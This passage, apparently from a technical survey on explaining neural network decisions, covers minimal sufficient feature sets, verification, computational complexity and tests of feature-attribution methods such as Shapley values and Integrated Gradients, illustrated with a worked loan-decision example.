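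The two kinds of minimality differ when one feature is sufficient by itself. Suppose the model also adds 3 to the logit for a past bankruptcy (d), and the applicant has one. Then {d} is sufficient, since the logit can't fall below 1. The sets {a, b} and {a, c} are still minimal, but they are no longer the smallest, and no feature is necessary.

### Dropping features in order of their scores

Relevance scores can guide the search for a minimal set. The usual method, greedy remove-and-verify, has three steps:

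1. Start with all the features, and order them from the lowest score to the highest.
2. Try dropping the first one. If the decision cannot change whatever values the dropped features take, leave it out. Otherwise, put it back.
3. Do the same for each remaining feature in turn.

This takes one check per feature and always ends with a minimal set, but which set it finds depends on the order of the checks. Features b and c have the same Shapley value, 1.5, so an arbitrary tie-break decides which is dropped first. Dropping b first leads to {a, c}, and dropping c first leads to {a, b}.

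With the bankruptcy added, the Shapley values are 2.5 for a, 1.5 for b and c, and 3 for d. The search drops a, b and c and correctly returns {d}. But if the joint effect of a and b were 8 instead of 3, their Shapley values would rise to 5 and 4. The search would then drop c and d and return {a, b}, although {d} alone would still be enough. The scores of a and b are high because of an effect that requires both of them, which the search ignores when it orders the features.

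One can also start with no features and add them until the network's original prediction returns. *VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) does this with the features in an image classifier's last hidden layer, adding them in order of their contribution to the predicted class. The median image needed one feature in a ResNet-50 network and seven in a Swin-T transformer. These sets reproduce the prediction when all other features are set to zero, but the prediction might change if those features had other values.

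### Sampled and proven guarantees

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) accepts a set of features that is probably almost sufficient to settle the decision. An anchor is a rule such as "missed payment and high card use". Its coverage is the share of altered inputs that satisfy the rule, and its precision is the share of those inputs that get the same decision as the original. The method looks for the rule with the highest coverage among those with a precision of at least 95 percent, allowing a 5 percent chance of misjudging the precision. It builds rules one condition at a time, keeping the ten best candidates in each round. For text, according to *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), the default software looks for the shortest rule instead, because calculating coverage takes a lot of computation.

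Suppose 80 percent of people have high card use and, independently, 80 percent have a short history. Among people with a missed payment, only 4 percent have neither, so "missed payment" has a precision of 96 percent and qualifies as an anchor. But the lender would approve that 4 percent, so "missed payment" isn't a sufficient set.

Anchors helped people predict a model's behaviour in a small study of 26 students. On income data, students who had seen one anchor were right in all the cases they felt confident about, compared with 68 percent for students who had seen one LIME explanation. The anchor group also answered in less than half the time, but felt confident about only 43 percent of cases, compared with 89 percent for the LIME group. On data about released prisoners, both groups were correct about 98 percent of the time. Much of the benefit seems to come from knowing when an explanation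 doesn't apply. Anchors become long near a decision boundary. For one income prediction with a probability of 57 percent, the anchor needed nine of the person's twelve features.

A neural network verifier replaces the samples with a proof. To check {a, c} in the loan network, it fixes both features at 1 and lets b take any value from 0 to 1. The joint unit max(0, a + b − 1) then lies between 0 and 1, so the logit lies between 0.5 and 3.5 for every value of b. In larger networks, such bounds are often too loose to decide the question, and the verifier has to split the range and repeat the calculation on each part.

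In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) tested explanations without proofs by replacing each verifier check with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. This cut the average time on a credit dataset from 133 seconds to 5, but only 31 percent of the resulting feature sets were sufficient. On home-equity loan data, only 25 percent were. Samples can miss a narrow dip in the output. The sampled sets were also smaller, with an average of 2.7 features on the credit data compared with 3.8 for the verified sets, so a set may be small because it leaves out features needed to settle the decision.

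Simplifying the network can speed up the proofs. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) merge units that behave alike. The resulting smaller network outputs ranges that contain the original network's outputs. Any set of features that is sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original, but the reverse isn't true, so the first set found may be larger than necessary. The method then enlarges the network step by step, removing features from the set as it does.

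### How hard the search is

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, proved how hard these tasks are in the worst case. For a neural network with yes/no inputs, checking whether a given set of features settles the decision is coNP-complete. One counterexample is enough to refute a set, but no efficient method is known that can always confirm one. Finding a smallest set is harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete, one level above NP) because it combines a search over sets with a check of every possible completion. For a network with no hidden layers, a smallest set is easy to find. For a decision tree, checking a set is easy but finding a smallest one is NP-complete.

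Finding the smallest set remains hard even if it only has to settle the decision with high probability. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019) looks for the smallest set that keeps the output nearly constant on average when the other features are random. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a set much closer in size to the smallest one than the set of all features. These results are for the worst case, and the problem may be much easier for a particular network.

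### Additive networks

The search is much easier in an additive network with one sub-model per feature, because each feature's worst case can be calculated separately. Without the joint effect and b, the bankruptcy model's logit is −2 + a + 1.5c + 3d. The applicant's logit is 3.5, and the largest possible drops are 1 for a, 1.5 for c and 3 for d. Leaving a and c free can lower the logit by at most 2.5, to 1, which is still positive, so {d} is sufficient.

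The 2026 paper by Bassan and colleagues proves that ordering features by this worst-case drop always gives a smallest set. If a sufficient set contains one feature but leaves out another with a larger drop, swapping the two keeps it sufficient. A binary search over this order then finds how many features to keep. On home-equity loans, the method needed 5.6 features on average, compared with 15.6 for greedy search in a fixed order and 9.5 for greedy search that drops the least sensitive features first. It took 318 seconds there, compared with 146 and 250 for the two greedy searches, but was several times faster than they were on two other datasets.

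Refaeli and colleagues showed that this advantage disappears once sub-models can read several features, even if the number of features per sub-model has a fixed limit. Finding a smallest set is then as hard as in a general network, because each sub-model can test one short rule and their sum can be positive whenever at least one rule applies. A long list of such rules can express very hard problems.

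The printed proof has a gap because it limits every rule to a fixed number of features but also requires one rule to mention every feature, so it covers only small, easy problems. The theorem still holds, even for sub-models of three features. To show this, one can represent each yes/no choice in a known hard problem by two features, and subtract a large amount from the logit if both are off. If the set may contain only as many features as there are choices, a sufficient set must contain exactly one feature from each pair, so finding one solves the hard problem.

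### A stronger notion of sufficiency

Refaeli and colleagues get around the difficulty by asking for more than sufficiency. A set is strongly sufficient if the decision holds even when each sub-model can choose its own values for the free features, including different values for the same feature. In their example, two sub-models share one free feature:

| Value of the shared feature | 0 | 1 | Lowest |
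|---|---|---|---|
| First sub-model | −2 | 3 | −2 |
| Second sub-model | 3 | −2 | −2 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | −4 if each picks its own value |

The true sum is 1 for either value, so the remaining features are sufficient. They are not strongly sufficient, because −4 is below zero. Every strongly sufficient set is therefore sufficient, but some sufficient sets are not strongly sufficient.

The advantage is that the worst-case drops of the sub-models can again be added up. In the original loan model, leaving b free costs at most 3, which is less than the logit of 3.5, so {a, c} passes. Leaving a free costs 1 in its own sub-model and 3 in the pair's, a total of 4, so {b, c} fails. The algorithm works as follows:

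1. For each sub-model and each choice of free features, use a verifier to compute lower and upper bounds on the largest drop.
2. Use an integer program, a standard optimisation method for yes/no choices, to find the smallest set whose total drop stays within the logit. Do this once with the upper bounds and once with the lower bounds.
3. If both answers have the same size, return the one based on the upper bounds. Otherwise, tighten the bounds and repeat.

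For some networks, no compromise is necessary. Refaeli and colleagues merge all sub-models that share features, directly or through a chain of other sub-models. Merged sub-models then have no features in common, so strong and ordinary sufficiency are the same and the algorithm finds a true smallest set. In the example above, the merged sub-model always outputs 1. In the loan model, the sub-models for a and for the pair are merged, and the one for c stays separate. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the size of the largest merged sub-model, so this works only if the interactions form small clusters. If a network had a sub-model for every pair of features, all of its sub-models would merge into one.

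### Results on nine datasets

Refaeli and colleagues trained networks with small clusters of pairs on nine datasets and let each continuous feature vary by a tenth of a standard deviation. The table shows the average set size, as a percentage of all features, and the average time in seconds.

| Dataset | Features | Merged sub-models | Greedy, fixed order | Greedy, least sensitive first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
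| Income (Adult) | 14 | 19.5%, 867 s | 25.7%, 1,070 s | 23.7%, 1,090 s |
| Bike rentals | 12 | 23.5%, 243 s | 29.1%, 582 s | 32.7%, 2,216 s |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 1.6%, 46 s | 2.4%, 172 s | 1.7%, 166 s |
| Californian housing | 8 | 15.7%, 50 s | 16.9%, 10 s | 15.8%, 10 s |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 13 | 19.7%, 40 s | 31.5%, 1,334 s | 23.7%, 168 s |
| Diabetes | 8 | 8.8%, 69 s | 11.6%, 79 s | 9.7%, 59 s |
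| German credit | 20 | 31.3%, 216 s | 66.3%, 3,064 s | 54.8%, 1,620 s |
| Heart disease | 13 | 18.9%, 183 s | 24.5%, 921 s | 24.9%, 1,445 s |
| Home-equity loans | 22 | 21.1%, 710 s | 55.2%, 2,991 s | 62.3%, 3,216 s |

For home-equity loans, the new method needed fewer than five features on average, while the greedy searches needed 12 to 14. Ordering features by sensitivity made the greedy sets larger on this dataset, another case where a plausible order gave worse results. Greedy search was faster than the new method on Californian housing and, when it ordered features by sensitivity, on diabetes. Both datasets have only eight features, so greedy search needs few checks.

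Time limits may partly explain the gap on home-equity loans. The greedy searches took 50 to 54 minutes on average, which suggests that many reached the one-hour limit mentioned elsewhere in the study. A search that stops early can keep features that it would have dropped later.

The results were more mixed for strong sufficiency in networks with a sub-model for every pair. That method was fastest on eight of the nine datasets but found the smallest sets on only four. Where an exhaustive search was feasible, the stricter requirement made the sets modestly larger than the true minimum, with an average of 0.82 features instead of 0.62 on diabetes and 1.57 instead of 1.26 on housing. Exhaustive search finished none of the 200 cases on the German credit data, which has 20 features.

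Larger interactions remain a problem even with merging. On the bike data, networks with sub-models of up to four features produced a usable set within an hour in only 32 percent of cases.

### Many sets for one decision

One objection is that a decision can have many minimal sets, and naming one hides the others. For one heart patient, the strong-sufficiency method returned five features and the greedy search returned eight, with only four in common. The number of minimal sets can grow exponentially with the number of features. If a lender declines anyone with at least five of ten warning signs, an applicant with all ten has 252 smallest sets. Hiding the other sets matters especially where the law requires a lender to give the principal reasons for its decision.

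When there are only a few sets, one sentence may cover them all. For our applicant, that sentence could be, "Your missed payment, together with either high card use or a short credit history, was enough for us to decline." A longer list can start with the necessary features, although there may be none, as in the example with ten warning signs.

It also helps to list the minimal sets of features whose change would reverse the decision. For our applicant, these reversing sets are {a} and {b, c}. *Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution* (2023) uses the fact that the minimal sufficient sets are exactly the minimal sets that contain at least one feature from every reversing set. Here, those are {a, b} and {a, c}. The reversing sets are probably more useful to an applicant who wants to know what to change.

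### The allowed range

A proof covers only the values that the other features are allowed to take. On the breast cancer and diabetes data, the average set had less than one feature, so for some cases the set must have been empty because no change within the allowed range could reverse the decision. In the networks with all pairs, the average set for heart disease grew from 3.8 to 8 of the 13 features when each continuous feature was allowed its full range in the training data. A certified set is therefore hard to interpret unless the range is stated with it.

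The full range also includes combinations that no real person has. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) addresses this by checking only inputs that satisfy known constraints between features. If missed payments and high card use always occurred together, either one would be sufficient alone, because it would imply the other. The paper treats sets that apply to the same inputs as equivalent and reports only one. This shortens the list, but the applicant could be given "high card use" as the only reason, even though card use has no effect in this model without a missed payment.

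### Sets without weights

A set also doesn't show which of its members mattered most. *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation* (2023) proposes scoring each feature by the share of minimal sufficient sets that contain it. The missed payment gets 100 percent, and high card use and short history get 50 percent each. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) also turns the minimal sets into scores, starting from conditions that such scores should satisfy. Both approaches take a lot of computation when there are many sets to find.

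These shares measure something different from relevance scores. A feature that adds 0.1 to the loan model's logit would have a Shapley value of 0.1 but a share of zero, because it never affects whether the lender declines. The shares also do not show how close the decision is to changing. With {a, b} fixed, the logit cannot fall below 2, but with {a, c} fixed it can fall to 0.5, much closer to approval. Reporting this lowest logit with each set would give an auditor a simple measure of how securely the set fixes the decision.

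## Testing whether the scores and reasons are right

Nobody has a list of correct relevance scores for a real network, so a reviewer has to test the scores indirectly. It makes sense to start with the tests that take the least work, since a failure there can make the more laborious ones unnecessary.

### Completeness, repeat runs and a changed baseline

The completeness check compares the sum of the scores with the change in output. Gradient times input fails it for our loan applicant, with a total of 8.5 instead of 5.5. Sarpong and Commey point out that the check is trivial for methods that satisfy completeness by design. For those methods, it catches only numerical errors, such as those from too few integration steps. Badly wrong scores can also pass, such as 0 for the missed payment (a), 0 for high card use (b) and 5.5 for the short history (c).

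The next step is to repeat the calculation with a new random seed and the same baseline. The scores fail this test if the top reasons swap places or change sign. A larger sample usually fixes this, and if it doesn't, the software probably has another source of randomness. For continuous inputs, a related test called max-sensitivity measures the largest change in the scores when the input changes slightly. If the scores change a lot while the output barely changes, two nearly identical applicants could get different explanations.

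The reviewer then changes the baseline. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Sturmfels and colleagues in which most features' Integrated Gradients scores changed sign between a zero baseline and a mean baseline. Sarpong and Commey count this as a failure only if the researcher didn't state the baseline or presented the scores as the only correct ones. That seems right, because each baseline compares the input with a different reference. A list of reasons fails this test if one reason disappears under an equally sensible baseline and the researcher hasn't said which baseline it depends on.

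### Removal and insertion curves

A removal curve shows the classifier's output after each step as features are removed from the full input, highest score first. If the ranking is good, the output falls quickly. An insertion curve shows the output as features are added to the baseline in the same order, so it should rise quickly. The usual summary is the area under each curve, which should be small for removal and large for insertion. A ranking fails if its curves are no steeper than those of a random order.

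The Shapley value puts the missed payment first and ties the other two features, so the first two rows of this table are equally valid orders for our applicant:

| Order | Logit during removal | Area | Logit during insertion | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 3.5, −0.5, −0.5, −2 | −0.25 | −2, −1, 2, 3.5 | 1.75 |
| a, c, b | 3.5, −0.5, −2, −2 | −1.75 | −2, −1, 0.5, 3.5 | 0.25 |
| b, a, c | 3.5, 0.5, −0.5, −2 | 0.75 | −2, −2, 2, 3.5 | 0.75 |
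| c, a, b | 3.5, 2, −2, −2 | 0.75 | −2, −0.5, 0.5, 3.5 | 0.75 |

Neither the removal curve nor the insertion curve can settle the tie between b and c, because b's effect depends on whether a is present. Removing b first takes the logit from 3.5 to 0.5, while removing c first takes it only to 2. Once a is gone, removing b changes nothing, but removing c still lowers the logit by 1.5. Ranking c second therefore gives the better removal curve, while ranking b second gives the better insertion curve. A reviewer who looked only at the first removal would conclude that b matters more and that the tie is a mistake.

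For groups, the reviewer removes or inserts a whole group at each step. The groups should be the same size, since larger groups usually cause larger changes, but even with equal sizes the curves don't test for interaction. Removing a and c together lowers the loan logit by 5.5, more than the 4 from removing a and b, although only a and b interact. To check a claimed interaction, the reviewer needs four outputs: 3.5 for the full input, −0.5 without a, 0.5 without b, and −0.5 without both. Adding the first and last and subtracting the other two gives 3.5 + (−0.5) − (−0.5) − 0.5 = 3, which matches the claimed value.

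A stricter test asks whether the scores predict how far the output falls. Yeh and colleagues measure this by the average squared error of the predictions, which they call infidelity. For the loan model, we can check every possible removal:

| Features removed | a | b | c | a, b | a, c | b, c | all | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual fall in the logit | 4 | 3 | 1.5 | 4 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | |
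| Predicted by Shapley values | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5.5 | 1.29 |
| Predicted by removal scores | 4 | 3 | 1.5 | 7 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 8.5 | 2.57 |
| Predicted by 1, 0, 1.5 and 3 for the a–b pair | 4 | 3 | 1.5 | 4 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 0 |

The last row counts the pair's 3 as lost when either member is missing. The error falls to zero when we add the pair, which is good evidence that the pair belongs in the explanation. The result also depends on which removals the reviewer tries. If we removed only one feature at a time, the removal scores would have no error and the Shapley values would have an average squared error of 1.5.

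The faithfulness scores that Mehrotra and colleagues reported for H-Sets come from a removal test called ROAD, which replaces the highest-scoring pixels with noisy estimates and measures how much the classifier's accuracy drops. They averaged the results over 1,000 correctly classified images, with higher numbers meaning a larger drop:

| Network | ImageNet: H-Sets | ImageNet: Integrated Gradients | ImageNet: best other method | Birds: H-Sets | Birds: Integrated Gradients | Birds: best other method |
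|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| ResNet101 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| MobileNetV3 | 0.37 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

On the bird images, H-Sets beat plain Integrated Gradients by only 0.02 to 0.05. The test also ranks the pixels of the finished heat map one by one, so a high score doesn't show that the pixels in a set interact.

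### Why removal tests can mislead

Greying out part of a photograph makes it unlike anything in the network's training data, so the network's output may drop even if the missing pixels didn't matter. According to Sarpong and Commey, Hooker and colleagues showed that this effect alone can account for an apparently good result. Mehrotra and colleagues therefore chose ROAD over the standard removal and insertion curves. Another remedy is to fill the greyed-out area with a generative model, but then that model needs to be checked too.

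A removal test also needs a replacement value for each removed feature, and this choice favours methods that use the same baseline. Suppose we have two sets of Shapley values for our applicant, each correct for its own baseline. The values are 2.5, 1.5 and 1.5 against the clean applicant, and 0, 3 and 1.5 against someone with a missed payment but low card use and a long history. If the test resets features to the clean applicant's values, removing the first set's top feature, a, takes the logit to −0.5, while removing the second set's top feature, b, takes it to 0.5, so the first set scores better. If the test resets features to the other person's values, removing a changes nothing and removing b still takes the logit to 0.5, so the second set scores better.

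Redundant features cause a different problem. Suppose a lender declines anyone with a missed payment or a past bankruptcy, and an applicant has both. A fair method gives the two features equal scores, but removing either one leaves the decision unchanged, so the removal curve stays flat at first, as it would for a useless ranking. The insertion curve jumps at the first step, so there is good reason to run both tests.

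The tests can also give conflicting results. Sarpong and Commey cite a finding by Tomsett and colleagues that several popular measures of faithfulness correlate only weakly, so a method that ranks first on one measure often ranks last on another. Researchers who report only one measure may have chosen one that favours their method.

### Random weights and retraining

Adebayo and colleagues (2018) proposed replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers and recomputing the scores. The scores should change a lot. If a heat map of the scores stays nearly the same, it reflects the photograph rather than what the network learned. The best-known methods that fail this test are guided backpropagation and deconvolution, two older ways of drawing heat maps. A companion check is to retrain the network on shuffled labels, which should also change the scores.

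In the loan model, we could replace the weights 1, 3 and 1.5 with random ones, such as 2, −1 and 0.5. The Shapley values then change from 2.5, 1.5 and 1.5 to 1.5, −0.5 and 0.5, so they pass this test. A method that scored each feature by how rare it is among applicants, and rescaled the scores to the right total, would pass the completeness check and give the same result on every run. But it would fail this test, because the proportions between its scores would stay the same. Passing is only a minimum requirement, since gradient times input would also change with the weights but would still count the joint effect twice.

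Hooker and colleagues avoid unnatural inputs by retraining the network after removing features. Their test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), masks the highest-scoring features in all the data, trains a new network and compares its accuracy with that of a network trained after random masking. A method fails if masking its top features lowers accuracy no more than masking random ones. According to *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026), many popular methods did no better than random in the original study, and their ranking varied by dataset.

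A weakness of ROAR is that it tests a new network. If missed payments and high card use always occur together, the new network can rely on high card use when missed payments are masked and lose no accuracy, even if the original network relied entirely on missed payments. ROAR therefore measures which features carry information that the others lack, and a feature can score high or low on this regardless of how much the original network used it. ROAR also requires a full training run for every point on the curve, so a bank can't use it on a credit bureau's model, which the bank can't retrain.

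### Planted interactions

The most direct test uses a function or dataset in which the researcher has planted the answer. Tsang and colleagues did this with the 40-feature functions on which they tested ArchDetect. The full scores, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, were:

| Function | ArchDetect | Two-way analysis of variance | Neural Interaction Detection | Shapley interaction index | Shapley-Taylor index |
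|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of products | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.94 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Two ANDs of 20 features | 1.0 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Same, but one AND needs baseline values | 1.0 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| AND of 20 and a mixed AND of 3 | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Tsang and colleagues chose the last three functions to suit ArchDetect. The Shapley interaction index's score of 0.50 must also come from estimating the index with too few samples, not from its definition. In an AND of 20 features, a pair interacts only when the other 18 are present, which happens in one of 19 random orders on average. The exact index would therefore be positive for every pair inside one of the two ANDs and zero for every other pair, which is a perfect ranking. A practitioner using the same number of samples would still get the bad ranking.

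The *shapiq* software from Muschalik and colleagues includes exact interaction scores for 2,042 benchmark configurations, so a reviewer can measure how far an estimator's scores are from the exact values of the index it estimates.

When the known answer is planted in data rather than in a function, testers also have to check that the network learned it. Suwa, Silveira e Silva and Grisci (2026), in *Post-Hoc Feature Selection Layer for Neural Networks Interpretability*, trained a network on 500 records with 50 yes/no features, where the label was the XOR of two of them. The network reached an accuracy of 0.999, so it had learned the rule. They compared their method, which puts one trainable weight per feature in front of the frozen network, with Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and three others. Every method ranked the two planted features highest in all 11 splits of the data.

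XOR is a pure interaction, but the methods only scored single features. They found the two features that matter without showing that these matter as a pair, and two features with purely additive effects could have produced the same list. The rank correlation between splits was close to zero, even though every split had the same top two, presumably because the order of the 48 useless features was random. On a harder dataset with 30 informative features out of 100, the new method's top 30 contained 91 percent of the informative ones, compared with 96 to 99 percent for the other methods applied after training.

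For text, Sarpong and Commey recommend a protocol by Bastings and colleagues. The researcher plants a shortcut in the training data, such as a word that gives away the label, confirms that the trained model uses it, and checks whether the explanation method ranks the shortcut near the top. This tests whether the scores reflect what the model relies on, which a comparison with human annotations can't do.

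### When methods disagree

Reviewers often run a second method to see whether it gives the same answer. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction and 21 had often seen them disagree. Nearly all of them compared the top features, their order and their signs, and ignored differences in the sizes of the scores, which they considered incomparable.

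Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. We can apply them to two methods from the loan example. Removing one feature at a time ranks the features a, b, c, and keeping one at a time ranks them c, a, b:

- Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that both lists contain. For k = 2, it is 1/2.
- Rank agreement counts only the shared features that are in the same position, so here it is 0.
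- Sign agreement counts the shared features with the same sign, which gives 1/2.
- Signed rank agreement requires the same position and the same sign, and is 0.
- Rank correlation compares the full orders and is −0.5.
- Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order. It is 1/3, because they agree only that a ranks above b.

These are poor results for two methods that both calculate exactly what they are supposed to.

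Krishna and colleagues measured how well six explanation methods agreed on four datasets. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS reoffending data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple cases. Disagreement was generally stronger on the German credit data, which has 20 features, than on COMPAS, which has seven. In most comparisons on news articles, the two methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when scoring segments, but Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, had a rank correlation of only 0.001 when scoring pixels.

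In a follow-up survey, Krishna and colleagues showed people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would trust. In 86 percent of responses, people relied on arbitrary rules, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

Later work has found similar disagreement. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, a 2026 study of credit risk, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features but ordered them differently, and LIME's top feature was eleventh under SHAP. The paper advises against averaging such rankings because the result is "not the consensus of anything". *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that scores differ between types of models that make the same predictions. This difference need not be an error. If missed payments and high card use always occur together, one model can rely only on the first and another only on the second,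 and correct scores for the two models should differ.

The best reply to the disagreement finding is that many of the methods measure different things. Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement tells us about the model only if both methods use the same output, features, baseline and definition of absence. They advise checking these first, then measuring each method's approximation error against a run that uses more computation, and only then treating any remaining difference as a disagreement. *GRANITE* (2026) also traces disagreement to how methods fill in absent features and handle interactions, and it looks for regions of the data where these choices make little difference. The reply explains the cause convincingly, but it is less helpful to people whose software labels both methods' scores "feature importance", because the label doesn't show that the scores measure different things.

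Agreement between methods doesn't prove that an explanation is correct either. *XALIGN* (2026), which compares three methods on weather and credit data, treats agreement as a sign that an explanation doesn't depend on one technique, but not as proof that the relationship is correct or causal. Agreement is weaker evidence when the methods are closely related. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients consistently agreed in tests by Krishna and colleagues, but both multiply a slope by the feature's distance from a baseline, so they can make the same mistake. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains the network so that different methods agree more, which means their agreement is no longer an independent check.

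### The impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a limit on what anyone can infer from the scores of complete and linear methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is linear in this sense if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

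The setting is an input x, a feature j, a distance δ and a baseline. Let g⁰ and g¹ be two possible descriptions of how the output behaves when feature j moves by up to δ and the other features stay fixed. For example, the output might rise under g⁰ and fall under g¹. A user sees only the scores and applies some test to decide between the two. The test's specificity is its lowest probability of accepting g⁰ among all the models that behave like g⁰. Its sensitivity is its lowest probability of rejecting g⁰ among all the models that behave like g¹. The theorem states that, for every complete and linear method and every test,

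specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin toss that ignores the scores achieves equality, so no test can guarantee more than guessing does. The theorem makes two assumptions:

1. Feature j varies continuously around x, and the baseline gives some weight to values of j farther away than δ.
2. The class of possible models includes every function that behaves like g⁰ or g¹ near x and consists of two linear pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

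Two models whose only feature is an applicant's debt show why the theorem holds. The applicant's debt is 1 and the baseline is 0. In model A, the logit for "decline" rises from −1 at zero debt to 0.8 at a debt of 0.8, and then equals the debt. In model B, it rises from −1 to 1.2 at a debt of 0.8, and then equals 2 minus the debt. Both models output 1 for the applicant and −1 for the baseline, so a method that satisfies completeness must give debt a score of 2 in both. Yet paying off a little debt lowers the logit in model A and raises it in model B. Bilodeau and colleagues show more generally that for any behaviour near the input and any score for the feature, there is a model that has both.

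The theorem concerns the worst case, so they also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. The tasks were to tell whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance almost everywhere. On the tabular data, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better, probably because the tasks concern small changes near the input. On images, no method did much better than chance.

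The theorem shows that, without further assumptions about the model, we can't use scores from a complete and linear method to infer how the model responds near the input. If we know that the model is linear, the scores are enough. Sarpong and Commey summarise the theorem too broadly, as proving that no method can have a short list of desirable properties at once, but methods that are both complete and linear exist. Another reply, in line with their general view of such failures, is that these scores compare the applicant with a baseline and were never meant to describe small changes. This defends the scores, but it doesn't justify reading them as advice, as many people do.

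You et al. prove that single-feature scores must sometimes be wrong. They consider their own result bleaker because the proof needs only very simple functions with one group of correlated features. They also stress that scoring groups of features is a remedy.

Bilodeau and colleagues also suggest a remedy, which is to test the model directly. Suppose the output can't change faster than the feature does, and we want to know whether changing the feature by up to 5 percent can move the output by more than 1 percent. By their formula, five random trials detect such an effect with at least 92 percent probability and never raise a false alarm. Testing ten features at once takes about 20,000 trials. The theorem doesn't cover the loan model's yes/no features, but the advice still applies, since two extra runs are enough to distinguish b from c, which have the same Shapley value.

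### The case against Shapley values

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* argues that the mathematics of Shapley values introduces properties people may not want in an explanation, and that the results don't match what people expect explanations to do. The paper advises against using Shapley values except in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation.

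A more formal criticism of Shapley values defines a feature as relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set and irrelevant if it belongs to none. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that an irrelevant feature can have a nonzero Shapley value, that a relevant one can have a value of zero, and that an irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such wrong rankings occur in yes/no functions with any number of features. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) concludes that any tool based on these values is "fundamentally flawed". The paper suggests that the cause may be averaging over sets of features that an explanation shouldn't consider.

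An irrelevant feature can have the largest Shapley value in absolute value. In one example, a lender declines everyone with a missed payment unless they have a steady job, savings and a long history. One applicant has the missed payment and all three strengths, so the lender approves. The three strengths together guarantee approval and form the only minimal sufficient set, so the missed payment is irrelevant. If a refusal counts as 1 and an approval as 0, and the applicant is compared with a population in which half the people have each feature, independently of the others, the missed payment has a Shapley value of 17/64, or about 0.27, and each strength has −15/64, or about −0.23.

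The objection has a good answer in this case. The missed payment has a positive score because it pushed towards refusal, but the strengths outweighed it. A list of reasons for the approval should include only features that pushed towards approval, so it would leave out the missed payment. Also, a sufficient set identifies what settled the decision, while a Shapley value measures a feature's average effect on the output. But checking signs doesn't help when a relevant feature scores zero because its positive and negative contributions cancel. The critics are right that Shapley values are the wrong tool for showing that certain features were enough for a refusal.

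Shapley values do better when the aim is to reproduce the model. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) builds a simple predictor from each method's explanations and measures how closely it follows the original model, using R², where 1 is a perfect match. SHAP had the highest R², 0.085 to 0.096 above two methods that plot each feature's average effect and 0.258 above LIME. This shows that SHAP's scores contain a lot of information about the model's predictions. It doesn't answer the formal objection, because a predictor can be accurate overall even if the scores misrank features in particular cases. Muschalik and colleagues accept that single scores are too limited for complex models and see interaction scores as the next step.

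### What to report with the scores

Developers can also deliberately distort explanations while leaving the predictions almost unchanged, so even a full set of passed tests assumes an honest developer. Reviewers therefore need enough detail to repeat the work themselves. Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items for this, which they describe as a proposal and not an agreed standard. Filled in for the loan applicant's Shapley values, it would read:

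| Item | Loan example |
|---|---|
| Model, training and output | formula set by hand, no training data; logit for "decline" |
| Features, grouping and display | three yes/no columns, ungrouped; signed scores, not rescaled |
| Baseline | one applicant with none of the three features |
| Meaning of absence | the baseline applicant's value replaces the feature's own |
| Path or sampling | all eight sets of features |
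| Axioms satisfied and not satisfied | completeness and linearity hold; the scores don't identify joint effects |
| Approximation, seeds and uncertainty | exact, so no sampling error |
| Random-weight or shuffled-label check | scores change to 1.5, −0.5 and 0.5 under the random weights above |
| Faithfulness and stability | average squared error of 1.29 over all removals; identical on every run |
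| Known failure modes | splits the joint effect of a and b equally; scores depend on the baseline |

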